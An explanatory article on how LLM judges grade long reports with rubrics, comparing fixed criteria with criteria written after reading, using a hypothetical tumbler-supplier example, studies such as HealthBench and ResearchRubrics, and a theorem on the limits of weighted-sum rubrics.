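# Fixed rubrics and report-specific criteria in automated evaluation: can a grader have both?

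## What is fixed and what can change when a model grades a report?

Large language models (LLMs) now write research reports, market analyses and medical advice that run to thousands of words. Few of these tasks have one right answer that a program could look up, and grading by human experts is slow and expensive. Researchers and companies therefore give much of the grading to another LLM, known as an LLM judge.

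The simplest way to use a judge is to ask it for an overall score, but these scores are inconsistent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), researchers had the same judge rate each response ten times, and even the best models' ratings differed from their usual one about a quarter of the time. Many evaluators prefer to give the judge a rubric, which is a set of criteria with weights and a rule for turning verdicts into a score. A criterion is one requirement, often phrased as a yes/no question. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, take their definition from education research, where a rubric also describes levels of performance for each criterion. Rubrics used with language models often have only two levels, yes and no. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From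 Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call such minimal requirements atomic.

Evaluators disagree about when to write the criteria. Using the same list for every report makes scores easy to compare, but the judge will miss any failure that isn't on the list. A judge that writes the list after reading each report can catch such failures, but it may then grade two reports on different criteria.

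### How a judge turns a report into a score

*JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a buyer's request as an example of a task with several valid answers. The buyer wants stainless steel tumbler suppliers that are certified by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and have low shipping costs to the United States. A sensible buyer could act on either of two hypothetical reports. Report A is a table of five overseas factories, with a link, a certificate, a minimum order and a freight estimate for each. Report B recommends a single importer that keeps stock in an American warehouse, estimates the cost of delivery from there, and spends most of its length explaining why the higher unit price is worth paying.

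Report A has a flaw, though. Its top-ranked factory has a genuine test report, in its own name and for the right model, but the laboratory tested only the steel body, and nobody tested the plastic lid that people will drink through. Report B's importer has papers for both parts. An expert might well anticipate trouble with certificates, and Lin and colleagues' published guidance for such requests covers some of it: obtaining the full test report, matching the applicant's name to the supplier's business licence, and matching the model to the item on sale. Report A's factory passes the name and model checks, and the full test report helps only if someone thinks to check whether it covers the lid.

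Suppose an evaluator writes three criteria before seeing either report:

- Does each recommended supplier have a certificate in its own name for this model? (weight 3)
- Does the report estimate the cost of shipping within or to the United States? (weight 2)
- Does the report compare at least three suppliers? (weight 1)

The judge reads a report and gives each criterion a verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the report meets:

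S = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is the verdict on it. Report A, the one with the untested lid, meets all three criteria and scores (3 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 1. Report B names only one supplier, so it scores lower, at (3 + 2 + 0) / 6, or about 0.83.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, apply this formula to code changes that AI systems propose, with weights from 1 for "nice to have" to 3 for "must have". They hide the weights from the judge so that a criterion's importance cannot sway the verdict. Some other evaluators add criteria with negative weights for serious flaws. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give a version of the formula that divides by the positive weights alone, so that a response still scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and has none of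 the listed flaws. Lin and colleagues allow half marks. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, doesn't add up weights. Its criteria describe alternative ways of helping a student, and a response succeeds if it meets any one of them. Under a rule like that, an evaluator could accept either a comparison of several suppliers or a well-argued case for one, and Report B would lose no marks.

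Gerek and colleagues distinguish two errors in a score. The judge may give a wrong verdict, for instance by overlooking a freight estimate on the ninth page, or the criteria may be a poor sample of what matters, as happened with the lid. Researchers can test verdicts directly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares a judge's yes/no labels with human ones, including on research answers that average 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The choice of criteria is harder to test because Gerek and colleagues define their target as every requirement that a maintainer who knows the software would set, and nobody writes that full list down. Regrading the report on the same three criteria may expose a careless verdict, but it won't show that the criteria left out the lid.

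### When the evaluator settles the criteria

An evaluator can settle the criteria at any of five points. The table gives a criterion the evaluator might set at each point for the tumbler request.

| When the evaluator settles the criteria | Possible criterion | Do Reports A and B face the same criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for all tasks | Is the report clear and well organised? | Yes |
| For a type of task, such as supplier searches | Does the report link to every supplier it recommends? | Yes |
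| For one query | Does the report estimate the cost of shipping tumblers to an American buyer? | Yes |
| After reading a whole set of reports on the query | Do the safety tests cover the lid as well as the body? | Yes |
| After reading one report | Do the five factories in the table accept the minimum orders it gives? | No |

Criteria that apply to all tasks have to be general. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had judges grade mathematics, factual answers and creative writing alike on correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity and coherence, and writing constraints. Criteria for one type of task can draw on professional knowledge. In *FinProBench* (2026), a test of financial AI systems, each professional role has its own rubric, and 60 to 70 per cent of the criteria for a particular task come from the role's rubric. Criteria for a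 single query are more exact but take more work to write. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Evaluators can also mix levels, as in *R2-Write* (2026), where judges score a piece of writing on both general quality and query-specific criteria. In all of these cases, the evaluator fixes the rubric before grading and applies it unchanged to every output it covers.

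A grader can read reports before writing criteria and still apply the same criteria to every report. Tkachenko and colleagues' system reads a strong model's sample answers to a task and drafts five candidate rubrics. It keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the strong model's answers from a weaker model's, adds criteria for flaws that the draft missed, and drops any that the weaker model passes markedly more often than the stronger one. The result is a single rubric based on flaws found in actual answers, which the researchers apply to every response to the task, including responses that weren't used to write it. A prompt in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) does this on a small scale, giving a model one sample response and instructing it to write criteria that would apply to any response. A grader who read both tumbler reports could likewise notice the gap in Report A's paperwork and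 check both reports for it.

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and generates a separate rubric for each question-answer pair, tied to the mistakes that particular answer may contain. These report-conditioned criteria offer the most adaptivity, meaning the ability to change what an evaluation checks in response to the task or the output. They are the only criteria in the table that differ between Reports A and B.

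A judge with no rubric may be close to this last arrangement, because it must still apply some criteria, and these can shift from answer to answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this "situational preference". They had judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. They then had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1 per cent, and contradictions in the overall ranking (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) fell by 11.0 per cent. Most of the inconsistency remained, so either shifting criteria cause only part of it, or a written rubric only partly stops them from shifting.

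### Four meanings of "stability"

People who favour fixed rubrics often call them stable. The word has at least four meanings in this literature, and a single paper can shift from one to another. Lin and colleagues, for example, call their system stable because part of its checklist depends only on the query. Later they define stability as agreement with expert standards and treat low variation between runs as a by-product.

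The simplest meaning of "fixed" is repeatable, so that the same report gets the same score when the judge grades it again. Tiwari's experiment shows that repeatable scores can still be inaccurate. Two small judge models scored 300 answers three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, gave 97.3 per cent of the answers exactly the same score all three times. Yet the correlation between its scores and the human averages was only 0.275 (1 would be perfect agreement in pattern, 0 none), and it marked 23 points too high on average on a scale of 0 to 100. A stronger judge would probably match people's scores better, but not because its own scores are repeatable. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 judges on 2,377 student essays and found that averaging repeated calls made a score steadier without making it more accurate.

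Steady scores do not guarantee a steady ranking either. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, researchers had one judge score the same sample of answers ten times. The confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were about as small. Gerek and colleagues saw the same effect when they used fixed rubrics to grade four code changes for each of 100 tasks, five times each. More than two thirds of the changes received an identical score every time, but the four changes came out in the same order on every run for only 63 of the tasks. A ranking can also stay the same when the scores change, for example if a rerun takes five points off every report.

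Two scores are comparable when the gap between them comes from the outputs and not from the criteria. Gerek and colleagues compare raw scores only among code changes that share a rubric, because two rubrics for the same task may sample different requirements. Changing the judge also makes scores less comparable, even when the rubric stays the same. Sunkavalli's judges all correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), yet two of them differed by 219 points on the same essays, on an exam with a maximum of 1,000 points. Moving to a newer version of a model shifted scores by as much as 133 points. A developer who grades last year's system with the old version and this year's with the new one could easily mistake that shift for progress or decline.

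Agreement with experts most directly tests validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. How reliable a standard the experts provide depends on the material they judge. Tiwari's nine raters agreed almost perfectly about answers from a very weak model, with an average correlation of 0.967. Feng and colleagues gave graduate students pairs of answers that were much closer in quality, and had a different student judge each pair in the reverse order. About a third of the pairs received conflicting verdicts.

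### The dilemma

On the three criteria above, Report A scored 1 and Report B scored 0.83. The scores are comparable because both reports were graded on the same criteria, and a careful judge should be able to reproduce them. But they rank Report A first, which is the wrong order for any buyer who cares about the lid.

Suppose the judge now reads each report and adds one criterion of weight 3 to suit it. For Report A, the new criterion is whether the safety tests cover the lid. Report A fails it and drops to 6/9, or 0.67. For Report B, the new criterion is whether the importer has the tumblers in stock. Report B passes and rises to 8/9, or 0.89. The order is now right, but partly by luck, because the judge didn't check whether Report B's safety tests cover the lid. If they didn't, Report B would still have scored 0.89, but under Report A's criterion it would have scored 5/9, or 0.56, and come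 second. The gap between 0.89 and 0.67 therefore reflects differences in both the reports and the criteria used to grade them.

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues called this the "stability-adaptivity dilemma" and proposed JADE to resolve it. JADE uses criteria for the query alongside criteria for the individual report.

A grader that reads both reports first, and checks both lids, avoids the problem for this pair. The scores are again 0.67 and 0.89, but this time they come from the same questions. When a third system submits a report with a new kind of mistake, though, the grader has to either ignore the mistake or add a criterion and regrade the first two reports.

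## What does a rubric fixed in advance make possible?

The three criteria for the tumbler request ranked Report A first, even though nobody had tested the plastic lid on its tumbler. Evaluators still have good reasons to write criteria before they see any reports. They can then grade every report on the same criteria, so no report can score higher because its criteria were easier. If they publish the criteria and the grading instructions, other people can repeat the grading, look for mistakes in the rubric, and use it on systems the evaluators never tested.

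Writing the criteria first also stops a grader from fitting the standard to the answer. Someone who enjoyed Report B's long argument for a single importer might decide in good faith, after reading it, that depth of explanation matters more than the number of suppliers. The temptation is greater for a company that grades its own product, as OpenAI does with its medical benchmark, HealthBench. A company can still choose criteria that suit its models, but once it has published them it can't quietly change them when a competitor does well.

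### Grading with and without a scoring guide

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, published in August, Jhen-Ke Lin (2026) tested how much LLM judges depend on fixed marking guides. Lin used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects. A strong model read the exam papers once and extracted each question, along with any scoring guidance the exam board had published. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran at three levels of reasoning effort, giving six judges. All six answered every question, then graded all six sets of answers three times. As a check, they also graded a blank answer sheet, which scored zero every time, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99 per cent.

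Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = σ²(answers) / (σ²(answers) + σ²(judges) + σ²(residual))

The judges term is large when some judges are consistently more generous than others. The residual covers everything else, such as one judge's dislike of one answer. An ICC of 1 means that the score is the same whoever does the grading, and an ICC of 0 means that the score depends on the grader and not on the answer.

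The ICC was 0.466 for the six questions with no scoring guide, or at most a reference answer, and 0.944 for the six with two or more criteria. Lin explains that the difference comes from the spread of the scores, not from better agreement between judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most and least generous judges were on average 0.080 apart on the same answer without a guide, and 0.085 apart with several criteria. But without a guide, the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark, with a standard deviation of only 0.043 between answers, compared with 0.233 for the questions with several criteria. The variance between answers is the square of these figures. If judges and residual together add a variance of 0.0025 in both cases, the ICC formula gives about 0.43 for the first group and 0.96 for the second.

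The low ICC therefore means the judges barely separated the answers. It doesn't show that a guide would have helped, because the two groups contain different questions. Four of the six questions without a guide asked for essays, and the models may have written equally good ones.

In a second test, Lin had the judges regrade the answers to 12 questions, once with only the official answer (where the exam board had published one) and once with no guidance. The ICC was 0.880 with the full guide and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference. With no guidance, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7 points out of 100. The judges could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could work out for themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer to check a response, the spread between answers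 shrank to about a third of what it had been.

So the guide helped mainly by giving the judges the right answer. That makes the result hard to apply to research reports, because few of them have an official answer. The essays are the closest thing to a report in Lin's experiment, and the guide helped little with those. Even with 26 levels to choose from, the judges gave the six models' essays scores within 0.04 of one another. No human marked the essays, so nobody knows whether they deserved such similar scores.

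Criteria written for a single query can partly replace an official answer, though, because they can contain facts. If a criterion for a report on tumblers is whether the safety tests include the lid, the judge doesn't have to work out what a buyer should worry about, as it would if the criterion were only that the report "covers safety".

Lin's results also suggest that fixed rubrics can lower the cost of grading. When the judges had the scoring guides, the choice of judge explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in scores. Two stronger and more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same marks as the cheap ones. An evaluator can therefore pay for expertise once, to write a good scoring guide, and then grade with cheap models.

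### What expert-written rubrics cost

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. HTN reported in *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) that 262 physicians practising across 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later Chinese benchmark, gives HealthBench's median as 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts each criterion once for every conversation it belongs to, and finds that physicians wrote 85.9 per cent of these instances for one conversation only. The rest come from 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share.

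*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) applies the same approach to research reports, with 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests. One person drafted a request and its criteria, a second reviewed them and revised them with the first, and a third checked the result independently. Sharma and colleagues didn't let a language model draft anything, because people who review a model's draft may stay too close to it. The writers gave each criterion a weight from −5 to 5, and reserved 4 and 5 for requirements without which a report would be fundamentally flawed. Sharma and colleagues call the writers experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or engineering who chose subjects they knew. They didn't recruit a specialist for each request.

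The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per request and a little over an hour per criterion. That effort may be worthwhile for a benchmark that many laboratories will use for years. But it doesn't help a buyer who wants to grade two reports on tumblers today, because none of the 101 rubrics covers their question.

Sharma and colleagues used the rubrics to grade three commercial research systems. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored highest, at 67.7 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's system at 66.4 and Perplexity's at 56.6. Nine people also graded all 303 reports, so that the researchers could compare the LLM judges' verdicts with human ones. They measured agreement with macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, however common each is. The judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76. When the researchers allowed half marks,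 agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57.

Adding short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised judges' agreement with people by 0.01 to 0.03. This small gain fits Lin's finding that judges benefit from being given part of the answer. Agreement fell sharply when a language model padded out the criteria, so length alone does not make them better.

### Reusing and repairing an open standard

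Other researchers have been able to make heavy use of HealthBench because OpenAI published more than the final scores. *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, against HealthBench's criteria. It used the same judge model, prompt and settings as OpenAI, and tested the judge against thousands of physician grades released with the benchmark. Because the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, the researchers could also rescore the summaries without the criteria about seeking medical care.

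Open criteria also let outsiders find mistakes. In November 2026, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan by clinicians, reported that some criteria were unfinished and that others contradicted each other because lists from different physicians had been combined into one rubric. In a conversation about leg cramps, one criterion gives 9 points for telling the user to see a doctor within a few days if severe cramps persist, and another takes away 9 points for failing to say so, so this advice makes a difference of 18 points. The reviewers deleted the negative version. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) calls this fault redundancy and lists six others, including subjective wording and requirements that the user never asked for.

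Repairing a rubric changes the test, so graders must regrade old responses before comparing them with new ones. The same applies to successors such as HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI launched in April 2026 with physician-written conversations, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's).

Some disagreements may remain however well the criteria are worded. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' grades. Each case was one criterion applied to one response, usually by two physicians, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. The choice of criterion explained only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement. HealthBench's judge agrees with physicians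 about as often as they agree with each other, so it would be hard to show that any new judge was better.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

If several judges disagree about a criterion, an evaluator might try to make it clearer. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in October in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade a sample of items, and picked out the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote those parts and added examples where suitable ones existed. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other parts. The researchers looked at the human ratings for the test items only after finalising the rubrics.

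On a set of news summaries, clarifying the disputed parts of the rubric raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Rewriting the other parts had almost no effect. But the clarified rubric did not improve the judges' agreement with three experts who had rated the same summaries. The rank correlation between the judges' average scores and the experts' was 0.501 with the original rubric and 0.494 with the clarified one, a difference well within the margin of error.

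In the tumbler request, for example, the first criterion requires a certificate for the model on sale, and judges might disagree about whether a test of the steel body alone is enough. An editor could end the disagreement by adding that any genuine test report for the model counts. The judges would then all pass Report A, but a safety expert would still fail it. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then asking people or going back to the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

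Judges can also share a mistake when the wording is clear. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used a HealthBench criterion that a response should fail if it asks the user follow-up questions. Two judges from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both passed a response that consisted only of questions, so a panel of the two would have agreed on the wrong verdict. Haiku correctly explained that the response failed, but then marked the criterion as met.

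The repair had no clear effect on two other datasets. In HealthBench, the edits changed only 5 of the 34 shared criteria, so they could hardly have made much difference. In a set of chatbot dialogues, agreement among the judges rose by 0.027, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A researcher could have claimed this as a success, but Han and Kim had decided before the test not to count any change smaller than 0.05, so they reported no effect. The threshold kept them from changing the standard after seeing the result, as a fixed rubric does for a grader.

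Their experiment has limits. Three of the five judges belong to the same family as the model that rewrote the rubrics, and the researchers didn't test whether scores before and after the rewrite were close enough to count as equal. But Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, saw a similar pattern when they added typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to judges' instructions. More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to these changes, but hardly any better at telling responses apart. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how natural a dialogue sounded, its sensitivity to wording fell from 0.29 to 0.12, while its reliability in separating the dialogues went from 0.85 to 0.84.

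### Do judges notice when quality changes?

Tiwari's experiment showed that repeatable scores can be inaccurate. They can also come from judges that give different answers nearly the same score. In Lin's experiment, scores varied least between gradings on the questions without a scoring guide.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this problem directly in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, published in August. They argue that a good judge should change its verdict when an edit alters quality and keep it when an edit doesn't. Being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. They tested judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, because a very small edit can change the right answer. Some edits turned a finding about one river basin into a claim about all basins, or "may improve" into "improves". Others changed only the formatting, tone or word order.

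Three people labelled each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and the researchers kept an edit only if a majority confirmed its effect. Seven judges then graded the sentences on a numerical scale. For each judge, the researchers chose a cut-off for turning grades into verdicts so that at least 90 per cent of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits.

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that overstated a claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56.1 per cent of the overstatements, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, caught 9.3 per cent. The judges caught more of the edits that extended a claim to more cases (38.3 per cent) than of those that made it more certain (26.2 per cent). If a research report dropped the word "may" from a source's findings, most of these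 judges would not change their verdict.

The test used single sentences, and none of the seven models was its developer's strongest, so a leading model grading a full report might do better. A judge may also have lowered its grade, but not enough to cross the cut-off. Chen and colleagues didn't compare fixed criteria with criteria written after reading, so a grader that adapts its criteria to each report could have the same weakness.

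OpenAI reports HealthBench scores for its models of 32.0 per cent for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 67.2 per cent for GPT-5 thinking, released in 2025. Both models faced the same criteria, so if repeated gradings give similar scores, the gap isn't due to chance, and a reader can conclude that the judge found many more of the physicians' requirements in the newer model's responses. Whether patients would get better advice depends on whether the judge applies those requirements as a physician would and whether the physicians listed everything that matters, and grading the same responses again can't establish either.

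## What does a fixed rubric miss?

Physicians finished writing HealthBench's criteria before OpenAI released GPT-5. If GPT-5's responses contain a kind of mistake that none of the physicians thought of, the score won't reflect that mistake. Similarly, the tumbler criteria didn't cover the untested lid.

A more careful evaluator might have thought of the lid, but some researchers argue that nobody, however careful, can list everything that matters before seeing the work. They base this partly on watching people grade and partly on a mathematical proof.

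### Discovering criteria by grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people build an automatic grader. All nine had built products with language models before. The researchers gave them 100 tweets. From each tweet, GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known people or other entities and written a sentence about each, under instructions not to extract hashtags. The participants had to devise checks that would distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

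They had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool the researchers built. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the task's instructions, and the user edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks. Users can also grade some outputs before they choose criteria, and two of the nine participants did.

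Shankar and colleagues found that people needed criteria to grade outputs, but worked out their criteria by grading. They call this "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

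The rule about hashtags turned out to be ambiguous too. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want the output to list Nike at all, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the hash sign. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Adding a criterion for a newly noticed fault makes a rubric more complete. Relaxing "all" to "most" is less clearly an improvement. The original rule may have been unreasonable, or the participants may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks. This made the marks easier to compare, but they no longer reflected what the participant thought of the output.

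Shankar and colleagues conclude that criteria can't be completely determined before people judge outputs, but a study of nine people working mostly on one task can't establish that. Some of their evidence also suggests otherwise. They report that GPT-4's suggested criteria reflected what eight of the nine participants wanted, and that participants typically deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. So participants could have had most of their criteria before grading, and needed to read outputs only to find the rest. In the tumbler request, though, one missing criterion was enough to rank the wrong report first.

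The researchers also tested EvalGen themselves on 84 outputs from a system that extracts information from conversations between doctors and patients. Their three criteria were the length of the output, the presence of six required fields, and the absence of personal details. The resulting checks caught only a third of the 27 outputs the researchers had marked as bad. Either the criteria left out some faults or the checks applied the criteria badly, but the figures don't show which.

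Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on a final list of criteria even with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to a court, where judges keep refining a standard as new cases arrive. Their sessions were too short to test the idea. Only three of the nine participants went back to revise their criteria, although more than half said they would have liked to.

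*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) studied how people's standards change over a longer period. People rated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers used control ideas to measure how the raters had changed. If someone gave a control idea 6 points in the first wave and 5 in the second, the researchers would add a point to that person's second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas. Without this correction, a change in the raters could look like a change in the AI system.

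The correction works for a rater who has become stricter about everything, but less well for one who has started to care about something new. A buyer who has just learnt about untested lids would mark down Report A, but wouldn't change the mark for a control report whose supplier had tested both parts.

### The same argument in education

Teachers also revise their marking guides as they notice common errors and then regrade earlier work. Universities still have good reasons to set criteria in advance. *Mark My Words*, a study of marking in British universities, quotes official guidance that clear information about assessment reduces inconsistent marking and the appearance of unfairness. Some universities have made explicit criteria compulsory.

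Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that preset criteria can distort the marks for open-ended work, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. Sadler compares analytic and holistic grading. In analytic grading, the marker judges the work on each criterion separately and usually combines the results with a formula. Most rubrics for LLM judges work this way. In holistic grading, the marker first forms a view of the whole work and then refers to criteria to explain that view. Sadler claims that the two methods would give many works different grades even if markers never made a mistake, because analytic grading often misses characteristics specific to a particular work.

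Sadler accepts that for some tasks, criteria can cover everything of value. For example, a teacher might judge a method for solving a class of technical problems on whether it works, how efficient it is, and how well it copes with difficult cases. Some parts of a research report are like this, and others are closer to an essay. An evaluator can say in advance what makes a freight estimate correct, but not nearly as easily what would make a convincing case for paying more to a single importer.

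Sadler's argument is difficult to support because it requires a standard against which to compare the two methods. Sadler assumes that each work has a "true" appraisal, but admits that this begs the question and says there is no independent way to validate a teacher's judgement. If the two methods give an essay different grades, the difference alone doesn't show which is wrong. Holistic grading is also inconsistent when the marker is a language model.

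Sadler also doesn't recommend writing new criteria for each piece of work. A judge that writes five questions tailored to a report and adds up the answers isn't using a fixed list, but it still builds its score from separate verdicts.

*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) is the main reply to the critics. Panadero and Jonsson compared the objections with the evidence for them and found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and that critics tended to assume teachers use rubrics only for exams and other final grades. They want researchers to test the possible limits of rubrics empirically. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, which summarises the review for teachers, groups the objections under five themes. Two are close to Sadler's concerns: the limits of criteria and analytic assessment,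 and the dependence of criteria on context. According to the summary, the review found little empirical support for any of the five, and most of the remaining objections disappeared when teachers used rubrics to help students improve.

A lack of evidence against rubrics doesn't show that their criteria are complete, though. The benefits for students are also a weak defence of rubrics used to grade AI systems. In *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) found that in the most successful classroom uses, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced work, received feedback or assessed it themselves, and then revised it. An incomplete rubric can still help a student write a better second draft, but when AI systems are being compared, a missing criterion can change which system comes first.

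### A proof about weighted sums

In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical argument against fixed rubrics that add up weighted verdicts, as the formula for the tumbler reports does.

They start with the set of all possible pairs of a query and a response, each of which has some probability of occurring. Every pair has a true quality, R, which is a number that varies from pair to pair. A fixed rubric is a finite list of criteria, c₁ to cₙ, and each criterion also gives every pair a number. The evaluator can choose any weights α₁ to αₙ and any constant β, and the score is:

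Score = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β

The theorem states that for any such list of criteria, there is some quality function R that has zero correlation with the score, whatever weights the evaluator chooses. For that R, the rubric is useless as a guide to quality. An evaluator who wanted to predict R with the smallest average squared error could do no better than ignore the criteria and predict the average quality every time. The error would then equal the whole variance of R:

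min E[(R − Σαᵢcᵢ − β)²] = Var(R)

Here E means the average over all pairs, and the minimum is over all choices of weights and constant.

The proof treats each criterion as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Gupta and colleagues first subtract each criterion's average, which doesn't affect its covariance with anything else. They then define the inner product of two functions X and Y as E[XY], which is their covariance when both average zero. Two functions are therefore uncorrelated when their arrows are at right angles. Weighted sums of n criteria span at most n dimensions. If the space has more than n dimensions, at least one direction is at right angles to every criterion, and any R that points in that direction is uncorrelated with every weighted sum. Similarly, no combination of arrows lying flat on a table points upwards.

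The proof assumes that the space has at least one dimension the rubric's criteria don't cover. If there are only two possible reports and one criterion that tells them apart, a weighted sum can match any quality function, so the theorem fails. But there are so many possible research reports that no practical rubric could cover every dimension.

### A small example

Suppose four new reports on the tumbler request are equally likely, and the buyer cares only whether the total cost is right. The evaluator checks whether a report gives the factory's price without delivery (criterion A) and whether it adds a delivery charge (criterion B).

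| Report | Criterion A | Criterion B | Total cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Leaves out delivery | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Counts delivery twice | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Correct, because the price already includes delivery | 1 |

Half of the reports that meet criterion A are good, and so are half of those that don't. The covariance between criterion A and quality is the probability that both equal 1, minus the product of their separate probabilities, or 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 0. The calculation for criterion B is the same.

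Adding the criteria together doesn't help. If their weights are a and b, the good reports score a + b and 0, and the bad ones score a and b. Both pairs average (a + b)/2, so no choice of weights gives the good reports a higher average score than the bad ones.

The two verdicts still contain all the information the evaluator needs. The formula 1 − A − B + 2AB gives exactly the right quality for all four reports because it rewards a report that meets both criteria or neither. A weighted sum can't express that rule. The evaluator could also replace both criteria with a better one, that the total counts delivery exactly once. It would apply to every report, and someone could write it without reading any of them.

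The untested lid, by contrast, requires a new criterion. Two reports could recommend the same kind of factory at the same price and differ only in whether anyone had tested the lid. They would receive identical verdicts on the original three criteria, so no formula for combining those verdicts could distinguish them.

### How much does the theorem prove?

The theorem shows that every fixed rubric has a bad case, but not that evaluators are likely to encounter one. In the example, if Report 1 became twice as common as each of the others, the correlation between criterion A and quality would rise from zero to about 0.17. The theorem would still hold, but the bad case would be a different quality function. Evaluators also choose criteria that they expect to correlate with quality, so the quality function they care about is unlikely to be one that their rubric misses entirely.

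Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives insight into how fixed criteria can fail but doesn't refute the performance of such criteria in complex real-world settings. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues read more into the theorem, citing the paper as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions. They also cite research from the same year in which rubrics with several dimensions reliably approximated human judgements. The two findings are compatible, because a rubric can work well for the kinds of quality people usually want and still fail for some other kind.

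The theorem also applies to a grader that writes new criteria for every report. However the grader arrives at its final scores, they assign a number to each report, so they can replace a single criterion in the proof. Some quality function must therefore be uncorrelated with those scores, and the same is true of a human expert's marks.

Gupta and colleagues argue that adaptive criteria avoid the problem, but they present this as an informal conjecture. They assume that when a new kind of quality matters, the grader can search for new criteria until it finds some that measure it. A model that could do this would have an advantage over a fixed list. But the proof gives no reason to think that a model will recognise what matters, and a model that has never considered a particular quality may write five new criteria without mentioning it.

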